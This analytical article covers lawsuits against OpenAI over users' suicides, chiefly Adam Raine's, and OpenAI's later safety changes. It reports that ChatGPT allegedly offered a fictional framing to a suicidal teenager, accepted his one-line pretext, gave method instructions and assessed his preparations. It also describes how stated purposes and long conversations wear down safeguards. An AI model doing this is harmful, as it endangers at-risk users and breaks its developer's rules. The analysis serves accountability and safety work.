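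According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, OpenAI says Adam broke three of its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The third accusation rests on the fictional and academic purposes he allegedly gave. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarises it as a claim that he "repeatedly disguised his intentions". OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

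OpenAI's public statement of the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), is much gentler and does not mention misuse or the terms of use. In it, OpenAI expresses sympathy, describes the family's excerpts as selective, and warns that the answer contains "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life. In an update on 17 December, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the chat transcripts under seal, so more of them may become public if the court agrees.

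The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, and said that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. His colleague J. Eli Wade-Scott made a similar point to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and said it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

Edelson's phrase about programming is only partly right. The instructions ChatGPT gave on 21 March broke OpenAI's own published rules, which forbade giving method information even to a real novelist. The phrase better fits the earlier offer to help with writing, since OpenAI wanted its model to be useful to writers. The point about the last night is stronger, because Adam gave no false purpose then.

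### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

Under California law, a manufacturer must design for foreseeable uses of its product, including careless and improper ones. Carmakers, for example, must plan for crashes. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a defendant who raises a misuse defence must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm.

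Adam's claim to be building a character was hardly extraordinary. ChatGPT had raised that possibility itself in the same exchange, and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had said that users could reframe a request to get information the model would otherwise refuse to give. A company has no reason to forbid something it can't imagine users doing, so OpenAI's rule against bypassing safety measures also counts against it here.

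OpenAI also knew that suicidal people used ChatGPT. According to Tuquero, the company says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to steer people who show signs of wanting to hurt themselves towards help. OpenAI's estimate of how many users discuss suicide is weaker evidence that it knew, because it published the estimate six months after Adam died.

OpenAI could reply that it foresaw lies in general but could not tell which users were lying. It makes a related argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that argument depends on what the user had revealed. It is weak in *Raine*, because Adam had told ChatGPT about his preparations eleven days before he mentioned a character. It might be much stronger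 in *Lacey*, if Amaurie gave an everyday reason and had never spoken of suicide.

Even if the parents defeat the misuse defence, they still have to prove a defect. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California plaintiffs have had two ways to do this. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Or they can show that its design caused the harm, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

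A stated purpose matters most under the second test. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot must accept novelists' stated purpose to be useful to them, even if users occasionally deceive it. This would justify offering help with tone and psychology. It is much harder to see how it would justify providing a list of steps, which a novelist doesn't need.

All of this assumes that ChatGPT is a product. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument that it is a service, the strict liability claims fail, but the negligence claims remain. Foreseeability matters for negligence too, because a company has to take reasonable care against harms it can foresee.

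### What the terms of use can do

A false purpose breaks only one of the three rules, and it played a part in only some of the conversations that the family complains about:

| Rule that Adam allegedly broke | Which exchanges it covers | Main difficulty for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No use by minors without a parent's permission | All of them | ChatGPT had recorded that he was 16 and carried on |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | All those in which he sought method information for himself | It describes the same danger that the safeguards were for |
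| No bypassing of safety measures | The question about a character on 21 March, and any other exchange with a pretext | ChatGPT suggested the purpose, and on the last night he gave none |

Almost everyone this dispute concerns would have broken the rule against use for self-harm. Such a rule can warn users and let a company close accounts, but it can't serve as a safeguard, because someone who intends to die has little reason to fear losing an account. PC Gamer called it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on violations of its terms.

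As a contract, the terms are hard to enforce against a 16-year-old. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies first, the state's Family Code gives that right to the heirs or the estate's representative, so Adam's parents could presumably cancel whatever he agreed to. OpenAI's objection that he had no parental permission weakens its position, because it implies that no adult accepted the terms on his behalf.

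Adults such as Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin could not have cancelled their contracts with OpenAI on grounds of age. But California courts generally don't let a seller use a contract to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer, and a contract can't excuse fraud or deliberate injury. The available accounts don't show either man giving a false purpose, so OpenAI would have to rely on its rule against self-harm.

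Even without a valid contract, OpenAI could still use the terms as evidence to argue that Adam had been told not to do something and did it anyway. A jury would then have to decide whether he had read the terms and how much weight to give a rule in small print when the chatbot itself was offering to help with a character.

The misuse defence looks weaker when the user gives no false purpose, as in one of the newest suits. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to The San Francisco Focal, his father alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and that it raised existential ideas unprompted. When Mathias asked it directly whether he should kill himself, it allegedly continued the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.

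In this case the conversations were framed as study, and the chatbot seems to have supplied most of that framing. Mathias apparently didn't disguise anything, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes him as a boy who had a hard time lying. His family also seems to have known that he used ChatGPT, since his father says they never worried about it. That would weaken any argument about parental permission.

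### Did ChatGPT cause the death?

Causation is a separate question from misuse, and OpenAI's evidence on it is stronger. In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only one. By his own account, Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years. He was also ill and isolated, and he had other sources of information. A jury could believe that ChatGPT's responses were terrible and still doubt that he would have lived without ChatGPT.

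Adam's parents can point to how close together the conversations and the attempts were. Adam wrote to ChatGPT about his first attempt within hours of getting its instructions, and it assessed his preparations on the morning he died. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour, because method information is most dangerous to people already at risk.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own free act, so the defendant's conduct was not considered a legal cause of the death. California has softened this rule. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable if the wrong produced an uncontrollable impulse to die by suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could still control it. The court also held that a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable even without such an impulse,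 if the conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

Under this rule, OpenAI could argue that Adam's pretext suggests self-control, because inventing a cover story to get past a refusal takes planning. But Adam repeated a purpose that ChatGPT had described a message or two earlier, which takes much less deliberation. A person can also be capable of managing a conversation while being unable to resist the impulse behind it. The family could also argue that suicide shouldn't break the chain of causation at all when the whole purpose of the failed safeguard was to prevent it.

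*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) also favours OpenAI. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. OpenAI could make the same argument about a general chatbot. But the Raines accuse ChatGPT of failing to get Adam help and of supplying method information, and *Nally* offers much less protection against the second claim.

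The dates also make it difficult to blame the death on the pretext. Even if ChatGPT gave its specific answer on 21 March only because of the false purpose, Adam lived for three more weeks. On his last night, in April, he told ChatGPT what the arrangement was for, and ChatGPT confirmed that it could work. OpenAI would have to explain how the false purpose he gave in March contributed to that reply.

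Under California's comparative fault rule, courts divide damages according to each side's share of the fault, in strict product liability cases as well as negligence cases. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 20 percent of the fault to Adam and the rest to OpenAI, his parents would receive $8 million. So even if OpenAI failed to prove that Adam's use was unforeseeable, it could still pay less because he gave a false purpose.

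How much OpenAI would benefit from arguing misuse would depend on Adam's age, because the law compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. That standard is hard to apply to a boy in a suicidal crisis, because the condition that put him in danger also impaired his judgement. Some American courts refuse to reduce damages where the defendant's duty was to protect the person from self-harm. A 16-year-old is also less at fault for using an excuse that ChatGPT has just offered him.

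Adam's statement that people ignored his cries for help could also reduce the award by shifting part of the fault to those people. OpenAI would then be asking a jury to blame Adam for hiding his intentions and others for not noticing them.

A pretext could matter differently in suits that rely on criminal law. Four of the first eight suits plead negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under this theory, breaking a safety law counts as carelessness without further proof. The four suits are probably the ones that invoke the ban on deliberately aiding a suicide. It would be hard to prove that the aid was deliberate if the chatbot had been told that the question was about a character. But *Raine* is not one of the four, and no other suit clearly involves a fictional pretext.

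### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

OpenAI would not need to win on misuse or causation if the law protected ChatGPT's replies as speech. The main ruling on this comes from the Character.AI case, in which Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims to proceed on 21 May 2025. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech.

*Garcia* did not settle whether chatbot output is speech. Judge Conway held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes the ruling sound more final than it was. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

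This distinction between expression and design is hard to apply to ChatGPT's offer to Adam. The offer looks like expression because it consisted of words. The Raines could answer that they object to a design choice, the training that inclined the model to suggest acceptable purposes to people it was about to refuse. A court that followed Conway would have to decide which description fits.

The ruling also has limited authority, because a Florida trial court can't bind a California judge and the case settled before an appeals court reviewed the ruling. Its effect on individual defendants may matter as much. Conway refused to dismiss Character.AI's two founders from the case, and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says this has implications for other founders involved in a harmful product. The Raines are suing OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman personally.

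An older California case, *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), helps OpenAI. An appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the death was not a foreseeable result of them. But Osbourne had recorded the songs for the public years earlier and knew nothing about this listener, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies for one person, who had told it that he was suicidal.

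Section 230 seems a weaker defense. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Adam wrote the sentence about a character, but ChatGPT wrote both the offer before it and the instructions after it. OpenAI could argue that a model only recombines what other people have written, but the same argument would let almost any author deny responsibility for a book.

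The 2026 rulings have been about procedure and have not tested OpenAI's defences. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the February order coordinating the California suits also paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a separate suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Seeborg doubted that a related state case would resolve every issue.

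National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the coordinated proceeding will rewrite product liability law for AI. It may, but another court could rule on free speech first. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, the widow of a man who was killed has argued that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

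### Was it fair to blame him?

A jury can assign Adam a share of fault without deciding that he did anything morally wrong, because comparative fault is a way of dividing a loss. Moral blame depends more on what he could have been expected to do in his condition and on who his lie could hurt.

The rule Adam got around existed to protect him, whereas someone who lies to a chatbot to learn how to hurt another person gets around a rule that protects the victim. It is odd to say Adam wronged OpenAI by doing this, and odder to treat his success as a reason the company owed him less. People who design protections for those at risk of self-harm, such as bridge barriers, expect some at-risk people to try to get past them.

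OpenAI's best moral argument is that a deceived listener is usually less to blame than one who knew the truth. If Adam had opened a new account, disclosed nothing and described a convincing novel, few people would blame the company much for talking to him about his narrator, although giving him information about methods would still have been wrong. But Adam had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was suicidal, and it accepted a one-line denial. As far as anyone has reported, no employee read the conversation, so no employee was deceived either.

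Matthew Raine puts the whole responsibility on the company. In written answers to senators, Raine (2025) said that conversations about self-harm between minors and ChatGPT should not happen, "period", and that a company that wants children to use its technology for schoolwork must be able to guarantee its safety. On this view, the purpose a child gives makes no difference. No company can fully guarantee a chatbot's replies, but his point about schoolwork is fair, because a business that seeks out teenage users can't reasonably expect them to behave like careful adults.

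Some of the public anger was about how OpenAI conducted the case. Tangermann reports that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's funeral. He also quotes Emory Parker, a lawyer who thought the company should have left out the terms-of-use argument because of how the public would react. That advice concerns OpenAI's reputation, and the public's reaction doesn't determine whether the argument is fair.

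### Evasion, disclosure or both?

OpenAI describes a user who hid his intentions. Research suggests that people at risk of suicide often hide their intentions, and that many who do also give signs of them.

In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (2003), Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs examined the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or shortly after leaving it. Of those whose records included their last conversation about suicide, about three-quarters had denied suicidal thoughts in it. The study covers only people who died, so it can't show how often such denials are false in general. It does show that someone in great danger can give a reassuring answer even when trained staff ask directly.

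People often conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear what a listener will do. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent mentioned unwanted practical consequences, mainly being sent to hospital against their will. Alice Carrier objected to crisis lines partly for similar reasons.

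Hints are also easy to miss. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (2011), by Owens and colleagues, drew on interviews with relatives and friends of 14 young adults who had died by suicide. The warning signs had often been indirect or mixed with signs that all was well, and people who noticed something were afraid that asking would be intrusive.

Adam hid his crisis but also hinted at it. Tuquero reports that Adam told ChatGPT he had tried to get his mother to notice the signs of an attempt, but she had said nothing. Days later, he wanted to leave a sign for someone to find. In March he also told ChatGPT that it knew more about him than his brother did, and it replied that it had seen "the darkest thoughts".

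He had already told ChatGPT directly that he was suicidal, so his claim about a character is unlikely to have been an indirect way of telling it. He also didn't hide his condition from it for long, since he wrote to it about his first attempt early the next morning. Most likely, he wanted an answer, ChatGPT refused, and he said what would get him past the refusal. He evaded that one refusal but was otherwise unusually open with the chatbot.

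Another user's story could well be a disclosure. Someone who has told nobody might ask about a character to see how a listener reacts, and might say more if the reaction is kind. The same message could also be an attempt to get information about methods, and the person may not know which they want more. The studies concern clinicians, families and friends, so they can't show how often people disclose this way to chatbots, which are available at night and can't easily have anyone taken to hospital.

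The research suggests that a chatbot should give little weight to a denial that follows a disclosure. As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten people who say they are suicidal and later request method information want it for themselves. When the chatbot hesitates, half of those people and nine in ten of the others say they are writing fiction. About 83 percent of the people who say this still want the information for themselves. The claim would have to be much rarer among people at risk to make the request look safe.

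## What did OpenAI change, and for whom?

Since September 2025, OpenAI's stated policy has been to help adults, but not teenagers, with stories about suicide. Most of the company's other changes, including parental controls and the withdrawal of GPT-4o, do not affect whether users can get an otherwise refused answer by saying it is for fiction or research. The most relevant change for at-risk adults came in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when a later request looks harmless.

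### What OpenAI conceded in August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on 26 August, the day the Raines sued. The company admitted that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in longer conversations. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that violates the safeguards.

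OpenAI did not mention stories, research or any other purpose a user might state. Conversation length only partly explains Adam Raine's exchange about a character, because a single message from him was enough for ChatGPT to go from offering crisis resources to giving instructions. The conversation around that message may have been long, but if one sentence can undo a safeguard, making the safeguard last longer won't obviously help.

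OpenAI also conceded that its systems had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. Because these classifiers check ChatGPT's own replies, they could be useful against a pretext. Instructions written for a character look much like instructions written for a person, so a classifier can block them without determining whether the user is really writing fiction.

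It is unclear how much of this blocking happened in time. In August 2025, OpenAI described it as automatic and already in use. But Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports that former safety researchers said earlier moderation systems reviewed content only after the fact. The article also reports that OpenAI says it now runs classifiers in real time.

By then, OpenAI had already made one change that does affect how much a user's stated purpose matters. GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model that month, uses safe completion: it helps as far as is safe and leaves out dangerous detail. When a model can only answer or refuse, the outcome depends heavily on whether it treats the user's stated purpose as true. With safe completion, a user who claims to be a novelist should get help with the novel but no information about methods, so lying gains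 them less. OpenAI added this approach to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, replacing its earlier guidance on how to refuse, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Safe completion works less well when a response can be harmful without dangerous details. For example, GPT-5 wrote a goodbye note for researchers posing as a 13-year-old and labelled it fictional. The note didn't need information about suicide methods to be harmful.

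### Altman's two rules

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published on 16 September, Altman (2025) wrote that the model should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts a suicide. For teenagers, OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm "even in a creative writing setting". If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

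For adults, Altman mostly restated existing policy. His sentence about them is loosely worded, and someone could read it as allowing the instructions when a user asks for fiction, which is roughly what happened in Adam's case. But the Model Specs of 2024 and early 2025 banned enabling self-harm without an exception for fiction, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse such instructions. An adult novelist should therefore get a scene without instructions, as the rules already required when Adam asked.

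The policy was new for teenagers. OpenAI had written in August that it historically specified "a single ideal model behavior" for everyone, and added protections for users it knew to be minors as ChatGPT grew. Altman's rule removes the framing-based exception for teenagers, so ChatGPT no longer has to judge whether a 16-year-old is really writing a story.

If ChatGPT had followed this rule with Adam, claiming to be building a character would not have helped him get answers, and ChatGPT would have had no reason to suggest a writing purpose. The rule would have made less difference when he didn't mention a story.

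The rule also has a drawback, because a 17-year-old who wants to write about a classmate's death would get no help with the writing. A teenager who uses a story to bring up their own suicidal thoughts would get no help either, unless ChatGPT detects what the story might mean. Altman's plan to contact parents also depends on ChatGPT detecting this.

### What the under-18 rules cover

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles, which cover users aged 13 to 17, to its Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm, sex or violence, and refuse to help teenagers hide harm. If it finds a credible risk, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*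 (2025).

CDO Magazine reports that these limits apply even when a user presents a request as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". Knutsson describes the provision in almost the same words. The February 2025 self-harm rule had no such sentence.

It is less clear which limits the new sentence covers. In both articles, the sentence follows a list that includes romantic, sexual and violent role-play, body image, and advice on hiding unsafe behaviour from parents. Suicide methods are not on that list, presumably because OpenAI doesn't want to give them to users of any age. This leaves open whether a teenager may discuss suicide at all in a story or an essay.

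Altman had said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers. But in December OpenAI described safeguards that guide the model to "take extra care when discussing" subjects that include suicide, which implies that some discussion is allowed. A student writing about Sylvia Plath would get a careful answer under the December wording but might get a refusal under Altman's. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announces a separate teenage version, doesn't resolve this conflict. In it, OpenAI promises to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content while preserving their ability to "learn, create, and explore".

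The age split also needs a way to stop teenagers from bypassing it in conversation. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI distinguishes "root" rules, which nothing in a conversation can override, from "system" rules, which only OpenAI can change and which may vary with a user's age. Users' messages have less authority than either. In principle, a 15-year-old therefore can't turn off the teenage rules by writing "I'm 25".

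Adults got fewer changes. The October version extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, saying that the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. This is relevant to cases like Michael Lines's, in which ChatGPT allegedly spoke as God. A new section discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

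That month, OpenAI also said it wanted the model to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. A story could be such a sign, but the company did not mention stories. The summaries of Model Spec updates that OpenAI published between September 2025 and August 2026 include no new rule for adults who ask about suicide for a creative or academic purpose.

### Safeguards outside the rules on purpose

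Several other changes are meant to protect people whatever reason they give for a request:

| Change | Date | Whom it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | September 2025 | Teenagers with a linked account | A parent and teenager linking their accounts |
| Routing of sensitive conversations | Planned on 2 September 2025, revised on 3 October | All ages | A system detecting acute distress |
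| Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | Everyone using the app | Nothing further |
| Trusted Contact | From 7 May 2026 | Adults who sign up | A willing contact, automated detection and a human reviewer |

Parental controls let parents set quiet hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive a notification if the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress. Parents cannot read their teenager's conversations, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out.

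Adam apparently wanted someone to notice, so a notification to his parents might have mattered more than any rule about fiction. But they would have received one only if he and his parents had already linked their accounts and the system had recognised his distress.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would route conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI had found in testing that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. A month later, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, said it now handled these conversations just as well, and began routing many of them to it instead.

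In either version, distress triggers the switch. A calm question about a character shows no distress by itself, so routing would help only if the system also considered the user's earlier messages. OpenAI said that the router uses the context of the conversation, but did not say how far back that context goes.

Routing mattered especially while people could still use GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raines sued. Withdrawing it removed the model at issue in the lawsuits, but may not have removed the tendency to accept whatever reason a user gives. OpenAI did not change the API at that time, so researchers could still try to rerun conversations like Adam's, but without the app's memory and hidden settings.

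Trusted Contact lets an adult name another adult whom OpenAI may alert. The contact must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert, which gives the general reason but no chat details. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

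Joshua Enneking allegedly believed that something close to this feature already existed when he spent hours describing his plan to ChatGPT. Under the new feature, someone might have read it if he had signed up. People who hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone they know are probably among the least likely to sign up, and those who do can remove their contact at any time.

Human review could also make a pretext less effective. A reviewer who saw that a user had described suicidal preparations eleven days before mentioning a character would probably not accept the character as an explanation. But the automated monitoring has to flag the conversation first, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the monitoring treats fiction.

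In a smaller update in March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as replies that end with "If you want…", and presented this as an improvement in tone. A model that makes fewer unprompted offers may also suggest fewer harmless purposes for a user's request. ChatGPT had suggested one to Adam when it offered to help if he was asking as a writer. That offer was more specific than the phrasing OpenAI reduced, and OpenAI published no test of whether the update affected such offers.

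### When an earlier disclosure counts

The change closest to the problem in *Raine* came on 14 May 2026. OpenAI explained in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request can look ordinary alone but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The company had trained ChatGPT to recognise this and respond by refusing to give harmful details, calming the situation or guiding the user towards support.

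OpenAI did not mention stories or research here either, but the principle applies to them. A person's earlier disclosure should make ChatGPT more cautious about a later question, even if the question comes with a harmless explanation. The training is meant not to affect people who have shown no sign of danger, so a novelist among them shouldn't notice any difference.

OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries" so that ChatGPT can take a user's earlier disclosures into account in later conversations. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory feature. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only where there is a serious safety concern.

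The time limit would have mattered for Adam, because eleven days separated his disclosure from his claim about a character. A summary that lasted only a week would have expired by then, unless something he wrote in between had renewed it. OpenAI consulted mental health experts about how long to consider earlier context, but its announcement doesn't specify the period.

The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error could make ChatGPT miss a real danger, or treat a user as suicidal for describing a character's suicidal thoughts. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that errors don't often make everyday replies noticeably worse. But people writing fiction about suicide are a small share of users, so this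 result doesn't show how often errors affect them.

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI has published several measures of its progress in handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The first four rows below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the last two from the May 2026 announcement.

| What OpenAI measured | Comparison | Result | Method |
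|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use that did not fully meet its policy | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | 65% fewer | Company estimate |
| Replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 91% met the policy, up from 77% | Automated grading |
| Undesired replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer | Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies |
| Reliability in difficult long conversations | No earlier score given | Over 95% | Company estimate |
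| Safe replies when risk emerges during a long conversation | No earlier score given | Improved by 50% | Internal tests |
| Safe replies when risk emerges across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | No earlier score given | Improved by 39% | Internal tests |

The first two results agree fairly well. A rise from 77 to 91 percent means failures fell from 23 to 9 percent, or by about three-fifths, and OpenAI estimated a 65 percent drop in real use. This agreement makes it more likely that the October model was better by the company's standards. The test conversations were again deliberately hard, so the result doesn't show that 9 percent of real replies were bad.

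The comparison with GPT-4o is the most relevant to the lawsuits, and the only one in which people graded the replies. The graders were clinicians from a network that OpenAI had assembled. Across all the mental health topics they reviewed, they agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. With 630 replies, their disagreements alone are unlikely to explain a halving of the failure rate, but the 52 percent figure should be treated as approximate.

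A bigger limitation is that most of the figures combine failures that differ enormously in danger. A reply can fall short of OpenAI's policy because it omits a crisis line or because it gives information about self-harm methods. The long-conversation test is more specific, since OpenAI says it covers requests for self-harm instructions.

The May 2026 percentages are hard to interpret without starting scores. A rise from 20 to 30 percent is a 50 percent improvement, and so is a rise from 60 to 90. If OpenAI means that the share of safe replies grew by half, the earlier share was at most 67 percent, since no score can exceed 100. ChatGPT would then have given an unsafe reply in at least a third of these tests before the update, months after OpenAI had reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations. Both results can be true because the later tests concentrated on danger that became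 apparent gradually, but they suggest that the 95 percent figure left out much of the problem.

None of these figures compares requests with and without a stated purpose. Outsiders struggle to make that comparison, but OpenAI could have made it by adding a story to half of its test conversations, and may have done so internally. In August 2026, OpenAI added tests of its under-18 rules to its system cards. These tests cover self-harm, among other subjects, but the announcement gives no scores. The figures in the table also predate GPT-6, which came to ChatGPT that autumn.

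### Why OpenAI did not restore a flat refusal

The Raines want ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with users at all, and OpenAI's changes are much more limited. The family's argument for a simple rule also applies to the newer safeguards, because routing, age prediction and safety summaries each add a judgement that a system can get wrong and that a flat refusal would not need.

OpenAI's main reason for its approach to adults is freedom. Altman wrote that the company's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults", and that it wanted to extend their freedom as far as it could without causing harm. He acknowledged that the principles of freedom, privacy and teenage safety conflict and that not everyone would agree with OpenAI's choices. The company also believes that ChatGPT can give people a supportive place to work through their feelings and encourage them to contact friends,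 family or a professional, which would be hard if it ended the conversation.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares banning teenagers from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. This is a reasonable reply to lawmakers who want to keep minors off chatbots, but it doesn't answer the Raines, because a chatbot could refuse to discuss suicide and still help with algebra.

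OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree on more than the lawsuits suggest. Both want ChatGPT to withhold information about suicide methods from everyone, and Altman's rule for teenagers, taken literally, gives the Raines much of what they ask for. The two sides still disagree about adults, and about whether a teenager in distress should be able to keep talking to a chatbot while it encourages them to find help.

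OpenAI's position on the second point seems better for a teenager who has told nobody else, provided that the model reliably withholds method information, which GPT-4o failed to do. According to Knutsson, critics make a similar point about the under-18 rules. They note that earlier Model Specs banned excessive agreeableness, but the models kept mirroring users in harmful ways.

### An adult at risk, or a teenager taken for an adult

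Three of the five people whose deaths led to the first eight suits against OpenAI were adults: Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. The rules for teenagers would not have applied to them.

Suppose a 26-year-old tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has a plan to end his life, and on Friday asks for help with a story whose narrator does the same. Altman's rule for adults favours helping him, but the May 2026 update favours caution if ChatGPT still has a note of what he said. OpenAI has explained each policy separately, and neither announcement covers an adult to whom both apply. ChatGPT could write the scene without method information, ask him whether the story is about himself, or decline and talk about what he said on Monday, and any of these would be consistent with what OpenAI has published.

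ChatGPT could also lose his disclosure within one very long conversation. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that when a chat grows longer than the model can process, ChatGPT keeps the newest and most relevant parts. A sentence from weeks earlier may be dropped if it isn't selected as relevant to a question about a story.

OpenAI's changes for teenagers depend on identifying which users are under 18. Altman announced in September 2025 that the company was building age prediction, which estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI was in the early stages of introducing it that December. Since 18 August 2026, the company has automatically placed people in ChatGPT for Teens if it estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Teens restricts content about suicide and self-harm.

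When the system can't estimate a user's age with confidence, it applies the rules for teenagers. This protects a 15-year-old whose age is hard to estimate, but not one it confidently misclassifies as an adult. Neither the August nor the December announcement reports how often that error happens.

Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version are also much more likely to correct the mistake than teenagers wrongly given the adult one. Adults can have the restrictions removed by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). A novelist who can't get help with a suicide scene has a good reason to do this, though it may mean handing over identity documents. Teenagers with adult accounts have little incentive to correct their age and may prefer having fewer restrictions.

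Adam would probably have been easy to identify as a minor, since he used ChatGPT for schoolwork and its memory included his age. A teenager who rarely mentions school and gave a false birth year at sign-up would be harder to identify. If the system mistook that teenager for an adult, ChatGPT would apply the adult rule to a request for a story about suicide. OpenAI would also have no parent to notify unless one had linked the account.

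## What did Character.AI, other developers and lawmakers change?

Character.AI made the most drastic change of any company in these lawsuits. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which is how Sewell Setzer had used the app, though adults can still role-play. Other large developers forbid their models to give information about suicide methods, but leave it to the models how much weight to give a user's stated purpose in the rest of a conversation. California and New York now require some chatbot companies to respond to signs of suicide risk, but neither law has a rule for requests presented as fiction or research.

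### The first safeguards

On the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI introduced measures to keep minors out of sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company also said it had added a suicide hotline pop-up that certain messages would trigger.

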